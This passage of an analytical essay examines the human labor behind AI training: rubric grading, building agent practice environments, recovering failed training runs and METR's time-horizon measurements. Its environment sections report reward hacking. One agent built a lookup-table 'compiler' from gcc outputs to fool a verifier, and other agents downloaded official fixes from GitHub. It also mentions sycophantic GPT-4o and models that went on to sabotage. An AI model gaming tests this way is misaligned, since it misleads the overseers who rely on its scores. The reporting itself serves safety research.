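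A single recheck before training could not have measured that rise. People would have to keep sampling new outputs during training, especially those whose scores have recently jumped, so auditing becomes recurring labor. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) suggests assigning more human raters to items on which AI ratings are ambiguous. That would save money but miss flaws that the AI grader confidently rewards. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct bias in a larger AI-labeled set, which worked better than simply mixing the two. But human labels can't reveal a flaw that is absent from the items people check.

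The example also depends on the recheck being correct. On *GDPval*'s tasks, two experts disagree 29% of the time, so one expert's recheck could not distinguish a 5% error rate from ordinary disagreement.

### How much human feedback is still needed

Some researchers argue that strong models make most human feedback unnecessary, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. The best evidence comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which used no new human labels and no stronger model as a teacher. Its system compares answers in pairs and changes the criteria as training proceeds, so the model can't simply learn to satisfy a fixed list. In creative writing, which has no answer key, people preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. However, the comparison was with the starting model, so it doesn't show how much human feedback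 would have added.

Others hold that people must still decide what a good answer is when there is no way to check it. Lambert expects that AI feedback will never fully replace human data. The textbook describes human labels as noisy but with little systematic bias, and AI labels as consistent but more biased. More data averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that all the labels share.

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the best evidence for this side. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges assessing overall quality preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A better grader could not fix this because the rubrics omitted important faults. The judges were AI models, however, so the result shows that better criteria are needed, but not that only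 people can write them.

A failed ChatGPT update gives more direct evidence about human feedback. *Expanding on sycophancy* describes how OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. The users' reactions were also human feedback, and they were misleading. This is a reason to keep skilled testers and take their doubts seriously, but it is not a reason to collect more ratings from the public.

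The evidence favors using AI for most individual judgments and people for at least some of the work of choosing criteria and looking for new faults. This division can reduce the number of human labels per model while increasing the hours people work. In an example with invented figures, a developer uses AI grading to replace 100,000 human comparisons that took two minutes each. Experts then write 5,000 rubrics at three hours each and recheck 2,000 grades at 15 minutes each. The number of items people handle falls from 100,000 to 7,000, but their hours rise from about 3,300 to 15,500. Cheap grading may also make it worthwhile to train models on more subjects, each of which needs its own criteria.

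The wait for human feedback could still become shorter. People can't compare a new model's answers until it has produced them, but they can write rubrics months earlier and reuse them for the next model. When training exposes a fault that the rubrics don't cover, the developer has to pause while someone revises them.

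## Building the environments in which agents practice

A rubric can score a written answer, but an AI agent that edits files, fills in forms or sends messages also needs a place to practice. Developers train agents by trial and error in environments such as a software project with a bug, a copy of a spreadsheet program, or a simulated company with its own inbox and accounts. A program usually checks the outcome, so nobody has to grade each attempt, but people build the environment, write the tasks, and make sure the program checks the right thing.

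Developers reuse training tasks, which spreads the work of building each one over many attempts. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes that a model tries each task 64 times in a training run and that a developer uses the task in five runs, for a total of 320 attempts. If building the task took someone ten hours, the labor would come to less than two minutes per attempt.

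### Inside a coding environment

Many coding environments start from a pull request, a proposed change to a software project on a site such as GitHub. Suppose users reported that a calendar program crashed on leap days, and a developer fixed the bug and added tests. An environment based on that fix would contain:

- the project's files as they stood just before the fix
- the operating system, programming language and libraries that the project depends on, in versions that work together
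- instructions, usually taken from the bug report
- hidden tests, which serve as the verifier
- a saved copy of all the software and files, from which each attempt starts.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes two kinds of hidden test. Fail-to-pass tests fail until the agent fixes the bug. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the fix and must still pass afterward, which catches a repair that breaks something else. The report also warns that careless construction lets through environments that never run the intended tests.

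Dependencies can take a lot of work, because old projects often rely on software versions that are hard to find or that conflict. *EnvAgent* (2026) tested AI systems on setting up 54 projects. The general coding agents Codex and Claude Code got an average of 23.5 running, and a system designed for the job got 43.5.

Once an environment works, resetting it takes almost no human labor. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated package of files and software. Afterwards the training software deletes the container and starts another from a saved copy. It can also run 64 attempts at once, while a robotics laboratory would need 64 stations to do the same.

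The saved copies do take up storage. *SWE-smith* (2025), an early large collection of 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, reduced the storage needed by having all the tasks from a project share one copy. It takes up 295 gigabytes, whereas a separate copy for each task would take up an estimated 50 to 150 terabytes. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes a more radical proposal, SWE-World, which replaces the container with a model trained to predict how the container would respond.

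### Where software resets fail

Restoring a container undoes only the changes made inside it. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports that its containers were thought to be cut off from the internet, but 19 setup scripts had changed the setting. Every attempt started from clean files, but the answers were still online, and a later inspection of 5,314 trials found 21 confirmed downloads from outside sources. The verifier had counted 13 of the trials with downloads as solved.

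Live websites change between attempts, so an agent asked to find the cheapest apartment may face a different problem each time. Site owners may also object to the traffic, and Amazon has blocked most AI agents. An agent using real accounts can send emails or make payments that a reset cannot undo. Developers therefore have agents practice on copies. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a start-up that pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations, where agents can practice accounting or customer support without touching real money or records.

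A simulated company is harder to reset than a single program because approving one expense may change the accounts, an inbox and a calendar, and a reset has to return all of them to the same moment. *CrossEnv* (2026), which combines simulated applications into longer tasks, tested its resets by replaying known solutions after a reset. The solutions gave the same results as before.

Resetting an environment also doesn't make a model forget what it learned earlier. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained agents partly on historical betting and trading. In a cricket environment, the agents' bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market, probably because the model remembered some results. For an insurance simulator, the researchers altered historical storms so that the model couldn't recognize the season.

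### What environments cost and who builds them

The best public evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered information for Epoch AI from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks would add $1,000 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

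These prices are plausible given the labor involved. *AgentSynth* (2025) estimates that three hand-built collections of agent tasks took about 2, 4.4 and 17.1 hours of human work per task. At $50 an hour, the median wage that AITraining.jobs found for data work, that labor would cost $100, $220 and $855 per task, before any charge for management or profit.

Specialized start-ups build many of the environments, and investors are still funding them. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports one such investment. Older data suppliers have also entered the market. 茄子 reports that Mercor, for example, bought the environment company Deeptune in July 2026. AI labs also build their own environments, which keeps their training plans confidential and avoids paying a supplier's margin.

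Estimates of Anthropic's total spending on environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending in the tens of millions a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would reach only $450 million. But the first figure is only a plan under discussion, and the second covers only outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Wing invests in Bespoke Labs, so it has an interest in how the market looks. Both amounts are small compared with the $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026.

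Erdil and his co-authors argue that developers should pay more for each task because computing costs so much. They assume that an attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, so 64 attempts cost

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480.

Five training runs would bring the total to $2,400, and a developer that saved a few hundred dollars by buying a poor task could waste all of it. In August 2025 they predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. The prices Barber and Denain heard some months later were mostly lower. The three also work at Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks. They used the retail price of tokens, which may be well above what a developer pays to run its own model. But their argument explains why a developer might reject a task that costs almost nothing.

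More money doesn't necessarily bring environments sooner. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts were fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work were hard. A researcher at an AI lab said it was also hard to find people to oversee the work. One company's founder said the difficulty of making more tasks without lowering their quality limited the company's revenue.

### Automating construction

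AI can now do much of the building. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe a pipeline at the Chinese company Alibaba that turned public pull requests into 807,693 coding environments:

1. Mine candidates. The researchers collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They removed very large changes and those without tests, and favored those linked to a bug report. About a million remained.
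2. Build the environment. A coding agent installs the project and writes a short script to test whether the bug is gone.
3. Run a reference solution. The script must fail on the faulty code and pass once the original developer's fix is in place. If it doesn't, the agent revises it. On a separate set of projects, these retries raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.
4. Check for loopholes. A language model rejects any script that merely searches the code for expected text instead of running it.
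5. Filter by quality and difficulty. Another agent judges whether the instructions, software and tests fit together. Before reinforcement learning, the model to be trained attempts the tasks, and the researchers drop those that are too easy or too hard for it.

About 76% of the candidates from the first step became working environments. At 4.4 hours each, building all 807,693 by hand would have taken roughly 1,800 working years. But the pipeline depends on the earlier work of developers on more than 52,000 projects, who had already found and fixed the bugs and written most of the tests. The cost of the environments does not include that work.

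Other projects report lower yields, but each counts something different. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also builds environments from software projects, while *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) filters an existing collection of command-line tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examines web tasks that a model invented. *AutoGym* (2026) generates office tasks and reports a manual review of tasks from an earlier generator.

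| Source | What had to be true | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The script runs the code and detects the fix | 76% |
| *AutoGym* | Human reviewers find the verifier correct and the environment consistent | 72% |
| *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | The task can be completed | 49% |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | The environment builds successfully | 40% |
| *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* | AI judges approve it and a capable agent can solve it | 24% |

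Discarding faulty tasks improves training. Agents trained on the unfiltered web tasks learned little, because the environment caused many of their failures. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), removing either of two validation steps produced more tasks but a worse model.

People still check the results, but how much they check varies widely. Inspectors for *AutoGym* examined every task it kept to confirm that the answer was reachable and that the verifier matched the instructions. For *POSEIDON* (2026), which builds scientific environments, auditors looked at a random 600 without seeing the automatic verifier's scores. People judged 200 tasks for the scientific-terminal project and agreed with its verifier on 98% of them. Chen and colleagues' quality judge matched human labels only 79% of the time.

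Training in the Alibaba environments helped. Reinforcement learning raised one model's score on a multilingual coding test from about 32% to 42%. Another model improved from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, but it learned from 500,000 successful attempts by a larger model, so the gain doesn't come from the environments alone.

Generated tasks can also be cheap. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports a cost of one to three cents for each environment it accepted, while the prices Barber and Denain heard were thousands of times higher. Labs were paying hundreds of dollars anyway, which suggests that the cheap tasks could not replace the expensive ones. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Erdil says that tasks scraped from public projects, with the projects' own tests, worked a year earlier but are now too simple for the best models. This is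 a seller's view, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such tasks were still useful for some models in early 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments built in a similar way.

### Why environments wear out

A task teaches a model most when some attempts succeed and others fail, since common training methods work by comparing the two. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that 64 independent attempts include both outcomes is

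1 − p^64 − (1 − p)^64.

At a success rate of 2%, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 73%. At 0.1% or 99.9% it is only 6%, so nearly all the computing used on the task is wasted. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. The model would still fail some attempts at that rate, but it would learn more from harder tasks.

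Software can handle part of this work. Zarov and colleagues' training system automatically chose an environment less often as the model's progress in it slowed. But the system could choose only from existing environments, and once a model has mastered those, its developer needs new ones. Building environments, which is setup labor for a single model, therefore recurs over several generations of models.

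The other recurring job is closing loopholes. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training and then every one to three days during it, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. Over the run they made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments. The most common fault, found in 60 of the 147, was that the environment revealed part of the answer. In tasks from *SWE-smith*, for example, one standard command displayed the inserted bug and another restored the working code.

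When researchers closed one route, agents often found another. In a collection called OpenSWE, agents could find the official fix in the project's version history. After the researchers removed it, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Many environments download software during setup, so the researchers could not disconnect them all. Instead, they built a system of rules for which sites each container could reach and when.

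### How researchers repaired one loophole

In one of Zarov and colleagues' tasks, agents had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The container held sample C programs for the agents to test their work on. It also held gcc, an existing compiler, because the environment needed parts of it to assemble the finished program.

One agent ran gcc on the samples and stored the results in a table. Its "compiler" then looked up the right output instead of translating anything. The environment already guarded against this by grading submissions on copies of the samples with different variable names and spacing. But the agent had made its table ignore names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs. The agent scored 1,247 points, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

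Anyone who sees only such a score would think it was a breakthrough. In each audit, the researchers rebuilt the submissions from the three best sessions in every environment and checked what the programs did. To counter the lookup table, they altered the samples more deeply, for example by writing constants differently and adding redundant parentheses. The table then failed on 98.6% of the programs. They say the complete solution is to generate new programs for every test.

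If each of the 305 fixes took four hours, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be 1,220 hours. That is about seven months of work for one person, or two seconds for each of the project's 2.2 million tasks. The repairs need not have delayed the run, since training continued while the researchers made them and added new environments. The danger is what the model learns before researchers fix an environment. Zarov and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

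### Can models build environments for stronger models?

A model can create a task without being able to solve it. For example, inserting a bug is easier than finding one. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* builds its tasks from mechanisms whose solutions are already known. The model that writes the paper's environments succeeded on the first try 65.6% of the time and needed 1.41 tries on average.

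Chen and colleagues provide evidence on a much larger scale. They used their builder's environments in training Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The builder itself is a small model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. On 320 test projects it succeeded 78.4% of the time, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger general model. The flagship scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, but without a comparison run it is unclear how much the environments contributed. Human developers had already supplied the problems and solutions, so the builder only had to make them runnable and testable.

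*Step 3.5 Flash* reports that learning to build environments made a model better at coding, and that practice at coding made it better at building environments. This feedback loop could let each model prepare the next one's training, at least for software that already exists.

The hardest tasks are the most difficult to verify, because a task that no available model can solve may be either too hard for now or broken. The command-line project discarded tasks that its reference agent could not solve, which is safe but removes tasks that might be useful for training a stronger model. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would keep such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Building a task around a known solution shows with less work that it can be solved, but much professional work has no single solution.

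Verifiers are also a weakness, because a stronger model may find loopholes the builder never imagined. Mechanize asked models to write an emulator, a program that imitates another device, for the Game Boy Advance handheld games console. Most models tested their work by starting a game and pressing nothing, so they missed faults that appeared once someone played. A model that tests its own work this way would probably write equally shallow tests for another model. Mechanize could compare the results with an accurate existing emulator. A simulated law firm has no such reference, and someone who knows the work still has to decide what the verifier should check.

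## Keeping large training runs going

A large training run can use thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing, for weeks or months. Usually, each GPU works on part of a batch of data, then all of them combine their results to update the model before starting the next batch. A single GPU that fails or stalls therefore holds up all the others. To limit the lost work, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training. After a failure, the run resumes from a checkpoint and repeats the work done since then.

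| Fault | What the engineer on call sees | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dead hardware | An error message, and the run stops | Swap the machine and restart |
| Stalled communication | The run hangs, often with no message | Find the machine that the others are waiting for |
| Silent data corruption | Wrong numbers from a chip that seems healthy | Repeat known calculations until one machine gives a different answer |
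| Diverging loss | The model's prediction error climbs instead of falling | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change a setting |
| Reward rising for the wrong reason | Better and better scores | Read what the model is doing and repair the environment |

Hardware failures and stalled communication stop the run, so somebody soon notices. The other faults let the run continue while wasting computing power or damaging the model. When the reward rises because the model is cheating, as with the "compiler" that looked up its answers, the fault even looks like progress.

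### From OPT-175B to Llama 3

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 GPUs in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The run went through more than 100 machines in total, so the paper estimates that software restarted it at least 70 more times. By that estimate, people handled about a third of the restarts after hardware failures, or one every day or two.

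The loss, a measure of prediction error, also diverged. The engineers usually lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and went back to an earlier checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint took judgment. Divergence tended to come with a spike in the activity of the network's last layer, so they looked for a point after which that activity would fall. Some experiments failed. In one, they switched to a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back.

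Meta also released the engineers' 114-page logbook. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, estimates the job's uptime at about 52% to 59% by comparing the computation needed to train the model with the speed of the GPUs. It uses the highest speed the team reported, so the true uptime may be higher.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published less than three years later, covers 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. There were 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned, but only three needed significant manual intervention. The run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. "Significant" may leave out minor interventions, whereas the OPT team counted every manual restart, but the drop in the manual share from a third to under 1% is probably too large for the difference in definitions to explain.

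Several changes made this possible. Software kept a rolling record of communication between GPUs and saved it automatically when the run hung, which made the cause easier to find. Meta made saving checkpoints and starting jobs faster, and automated maintenance such as firmware upgrades. When machines slowed down without failing, software ranked the likely sources of the problem, and engineers usually had to investigate only a few. The hardware also seems to have been more reliable. Llama 3 used about 16 times as many GPUs as OPT-175B but had hardware failures only three or four times as often.

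The Llama 3 team saw few spikes in the loss and never had to step in to correct a divergence. A more stable training recipe had reduced the need for the kind of judgment the OPT engineers had to make, but nobody had automated that judgment. People still made other changes during the run, such as adding more mathematics and non-English text to the data.

### What a slow restart costs

Suppose a run fails every M hours, recovery takes R hours, and the software saves a checkpoint every T hours. A failure can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys T/2 hours of work. Each M hours therefore lose R + T/2, and

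lost share ≈ (R + T/2) / M.

The formula is a good approximation as long as another failure is unlikely during recovery. The 419 unplanned interruptions to Llama 3 came every 3.1 hours on average. (*TrainMover* (2024) gives 2.7 hours, apparently because it includes the planned ones, and 7.9 hours for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs.) With M = 3, the losses are:

| Who restarts the run | Recovery time | Checkpoint every | Time lost |
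|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 42% |
| A person | 1 hour | Training step | 33% |
| Software | 0.1 hours | 30 minutes | 12% |
| Software | 0.1 hours | Training step | 3% |

In 54 days, a run like this would fail 432 times. With half-hourly checkpoints, each manual restart would take an extra 0.9 hours, for a total of 16 days. On 16,384 GPUs, that is 6.4 million GPU-hours, worth about $13 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The engineers would have worked 432 hours, which at $100 an hour comes to $43,200, far less than the cost of the idle cluster.

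Manual recovery becomes impossible on larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work at a scale where something fails every 18 minutes. If a person needed an hour to restart the run, three more failures would occur before they finished. Even an automatic restart took up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training, before counting work lost since the last checkpoint. With checkpoints every half hour, the average run would fail before saving one.

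Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each training its own copy of the model and regularly exchanging results with the rest. When a GPU fails, only its group goes offline, and the others continue. The group then copies the current state of the model from its neighbors and rejoins. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises the productive share to 80%. They measured the stall on about 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on the model's quality with only 256, so the evidence that the method doesn't harm quality is less direct.

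### Restarting first and finding the cause later

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a system called ByteRobust that handles most failures without a person. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted about 55,000 incidents in three months across all the company's language-model training jobs. About 72% produced a clear sign such as an error message, and 11% were hangs, slowdowns or invalid numbers with no obvious source. In the remaining 17%, people had stopped a job to change its code or data.

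ByteRobust checks the machines every few seconds. It detects a crash in the operating system in about two seconds, a lost GPU in 10 and a failed network card in 30. Without these checks, the job would typically wait about 10 minutes for a timeout. The system then tries a series of remedies:

1. If the evidence points to a particular machine, replace it with a spare that has already passed its tests.
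2. If the cause is unclear, run diagnostic tests and replace any machine that fails.
3. If every machine passes, assume the fault was temporary and restart.
4. If the run fails again, go back to an earlier version of the training code.
5. If that fails too, rerun a smaller version of the job on groups of machines to find the bad one.

The last step can identify a faulty machine in two rounds of tests. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, the system tests them in consecutive groups of four, and the group containing 12 to 15 fails. In the second, it groups machines that leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. This works if there is one faulty machine and the fault appears in both rounds. ByteDance rarely needed this step. Across 19 of its largest jobs, it resolved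 1.2% of failures, while replacing a machine based on the live checks resolved a third.

ByteRobust saves time partly by restarting runs without first finding the exact cause of a failure. When a job hangs, the system may remove a group of eight machines even though only one or two are faulty. In one case it removed six machines and restarted the run without waiting for a diagnosis. Several days of tests then found defects in two of the six. To shorten the delay, ByteDance had to keep spare machines and leave some healthy ones idle.

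The system can also save a checkpoint after every training step while slowing the run by less than 1%. Saving that often with a common older method would have cut the GPUs' useful output by more than half. In a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97% of the time went to productive training. That is better than Llama 3's figure, but ByteDance's run was smaller and was interrupted only about once every 12 hours, judging from the number of incidents resolved.

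Some faults take much longer to fix than the average. ByteRobust took an average of 93 seconds to get from locating the fault to restarting for the most common error, but 71 minutes, and sometimes two hours, when calculations produced invalid numbers. Silent corruption can cause these invalid numbers, and the standard diagnostic tool from NVIDIA, the GPU maker, detects only 70% of cases of such corruption.

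Meta had similar trouble on a run with about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report that the run was productive 95% to 97% of the time and that software handled most failures well. But 37 interruptions involved numerical faults, which often needed manual investigation, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. All 37 interruptions came from just seven machines, so a faulty machine can keep interrupting the run until someone identifies it.

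Restarts that engineers choose to make, by contrast, can save far more time than they take. ByteDance's engineers kept improving the code during two large runs, including the three-month job, and by the end the GPUs did 1.25 and 1.58 times as much useful work per second as at the start. ByteRobust applied each update in about a minute. Changes that weren't urgent waited for the next failure, when the run had to stop anyway.

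Smaller teams have less of this automation. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs with hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare machines, swapped one in after each failure and relaunched the job from the latest checkpoint. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models trained on a shared cluster, where someone had to queue a new job by hand after every error. According to the report, the cluster's scheduling software can restart training automatically if engineers queue the next job in advance, so this manual work is weak evidence of how hard restarts are to automate.

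### AI agents on call

Almost all of this automation is conventional software, but Epoch AI's ratings for monitoring runs and operating hardware count only what AI does. A hardware task could correctly be rated 0 and still take almost no human time because an ordinary program does it, so treating every low rating as a sign of human labor would overstate how much human labor remains.

AI agents are more useful for diagnosis, where the cause may be one that no programmer anticipated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, a short description and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. That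 is close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale as worded, since a person made a high-level request and the agent did most of the rest. But Anthropic chose the example, and a crash is a relatively easy problem to solve because each attempted fix either stops it or doesn't.

Agents have also watched runs in progress. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the company's researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug GPT‑5.3‑Codex's training run and to track patterns throughout. OpenAI doesn't say how many faults Codex found or how much time it saved. *SIGMA* (2025) describes three agents that search a cluster's measurements for the source of a fault. They look for machines that differ from their neighbors or from their own earlier behavior, and they write new detection rules.

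Other projects let an agent decide what to do with a run. One agent in *LLMZero* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6 to check reinforcement learning runs every 5 to 30 minutes. It can let a run continue, stop it, resume from the best checkpoint with new settings, or start again. *AI Training Manager* (2026) gives a language model a narrower role. The model can change a run's settings during training, but only through actions that other software has verified.

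The *LLMZero* agent cost $635 to $1,146 per task for 488 to 709 GPU-hours of training, or very roughly $1 to $2 per GPU-hour. The researchers cut the number of training runs because of this expense. On a run with 16,000 GPUs, its cost would be a trivial share of the total, because the agent would need to make about the same number of checks per hour. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) instead uses a simple program to check whether the training process is still running, which lowers the estimated cost from more than $50 a day to eight cents. But that program can detect only that a run has stopped, and the agent doesn't read the results until training ends.

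### Deciding whether a strange curve means trouble

Routine recovery is easy to automate because it has a clear goal, which is to restart the run. ByteRobust can try one remedy after another until the run restarts, even though the same symptom may have different causes. In one month, for example, its largest jobs had 62 memory-access errors, 41 from the engineers' code and 21 from the infrastructure.

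There is no such test for a strange loss curve. A spike may be harmless, or it may be the first sign of bad data, a coding error or a faulty chip. ByteRobust checks for warning signs such as invalid numbers or a fivefold rise in the loss. Those checks might miss a slow drift, and they would not catch a reward that rises because the model has found a loophole. Someone has to decide what the curve should look like and whether a departure from it matters.

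The cost of a wrong decision depends on which mistake it is. Suppose that going back to a healthy checkpoint now would throw away B days of work, and that if the run really is damaged, nobody will be sure until D days later. Rolling back costs B whether or not the suspicion is right. Carrying on costs nothing if the run is healthy and B + D if it is damaged. If p is the chance of damage, and rolling back would fix it, then rolling back is the better choice when

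p > B / (B + D).

With B = 1 and D = 10, a 9% chance of damage is enough to justify a rollback. On 16,384 GPUs at the same assumed price, a needless rollback would waste about $800,000, while missing real damage would waste about $8.7 million and delay the model by 11 days. Someone has to understand the run to estimate p, the chance of damage.

Models are getting better at related judgments. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour while working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It gave its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had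 chosen badly, these results don't show that models have better judgment than researchers overall. The improvement between models is more informative because they were tested on the same moments.

Anthropic said in the same account that people were still better at recognizing which results to trust and when an approach was a dead end. The published accounts suggest a similar division of labor in training runs. Large developers no longer need a person for most restarts, but people still track down obscure faults, improve the code and decide what to do when a run behaves strangely. None of the accounts describes a large developer letting an agent decide alone whether to abandon a major run.

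These decisions probably take few human hours, and they need not delay the run. Training can continue while people investigate, so if the curve turns out to be harmless, taking a day to decide wastes no training time. If the run is damaged, that day's training is lost as well.

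## The human work behind measurements of autonomy

The best-known measure of how much AI can do without people is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* mentions that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Each measurement takes a lot of human work. Before a model starts a task, someone has stated the goal, installed the tools and written a verifier, and other people have done the task themselves so that METR knows how long it takes a person.

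### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The researchers took 104 from existing collections and wrote 66 very short ones so that they could include older, weaker models.

| Example task | Typical human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
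| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data files, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30 | 8 hours |

METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. The original study used more than 800 of these attempts, called baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total, or about 15 months of full-time work for one person. The very short tasks take 30 seconds or less, so almost all of that time must have gone into the 558 baselines on longer tasks, at about four and a half hours each. Only 286 of the 558 succeeded, and METR usually sets a task's length from successful attempts alone, so about half of the long baselines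 did not contribute a time. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no baselines and estimated the length themselves.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 24-minute tasks 80% of the time and ten-hour tasks 20% of the time.

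The curve averages very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

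Testing a new model takes more human work. METR's staff choose the software that gives the model its tools, then use a small practice set of tasks to find and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next they launch six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in total. The attempts should take about a day, but staff often have to restart some because the infrastructure broke or a task needed fixing. Afterwards, software and staff flag attempts in which the model may have cheated, and several people check the flagged attempts and correct the scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, so most of the calendar time goes to preparation, repairs and checking.

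### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty partly to a shortage of very long tasks and adds that the human completion times for these tasks were more often guesses. Choices in the analysis had also begun to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were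 unreliable.

Longer tasks would help, but their baselines are expensive. Suppose METR wanted three successful baselines for each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours, and that half of all attempts failed, also after 27 hours. Each task would need 162 hours of human work and the whole set 8,100, more than three times the hours of baselining in the original study. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $810,000. Many people could work at once, but each attempt would still take most of a working week.

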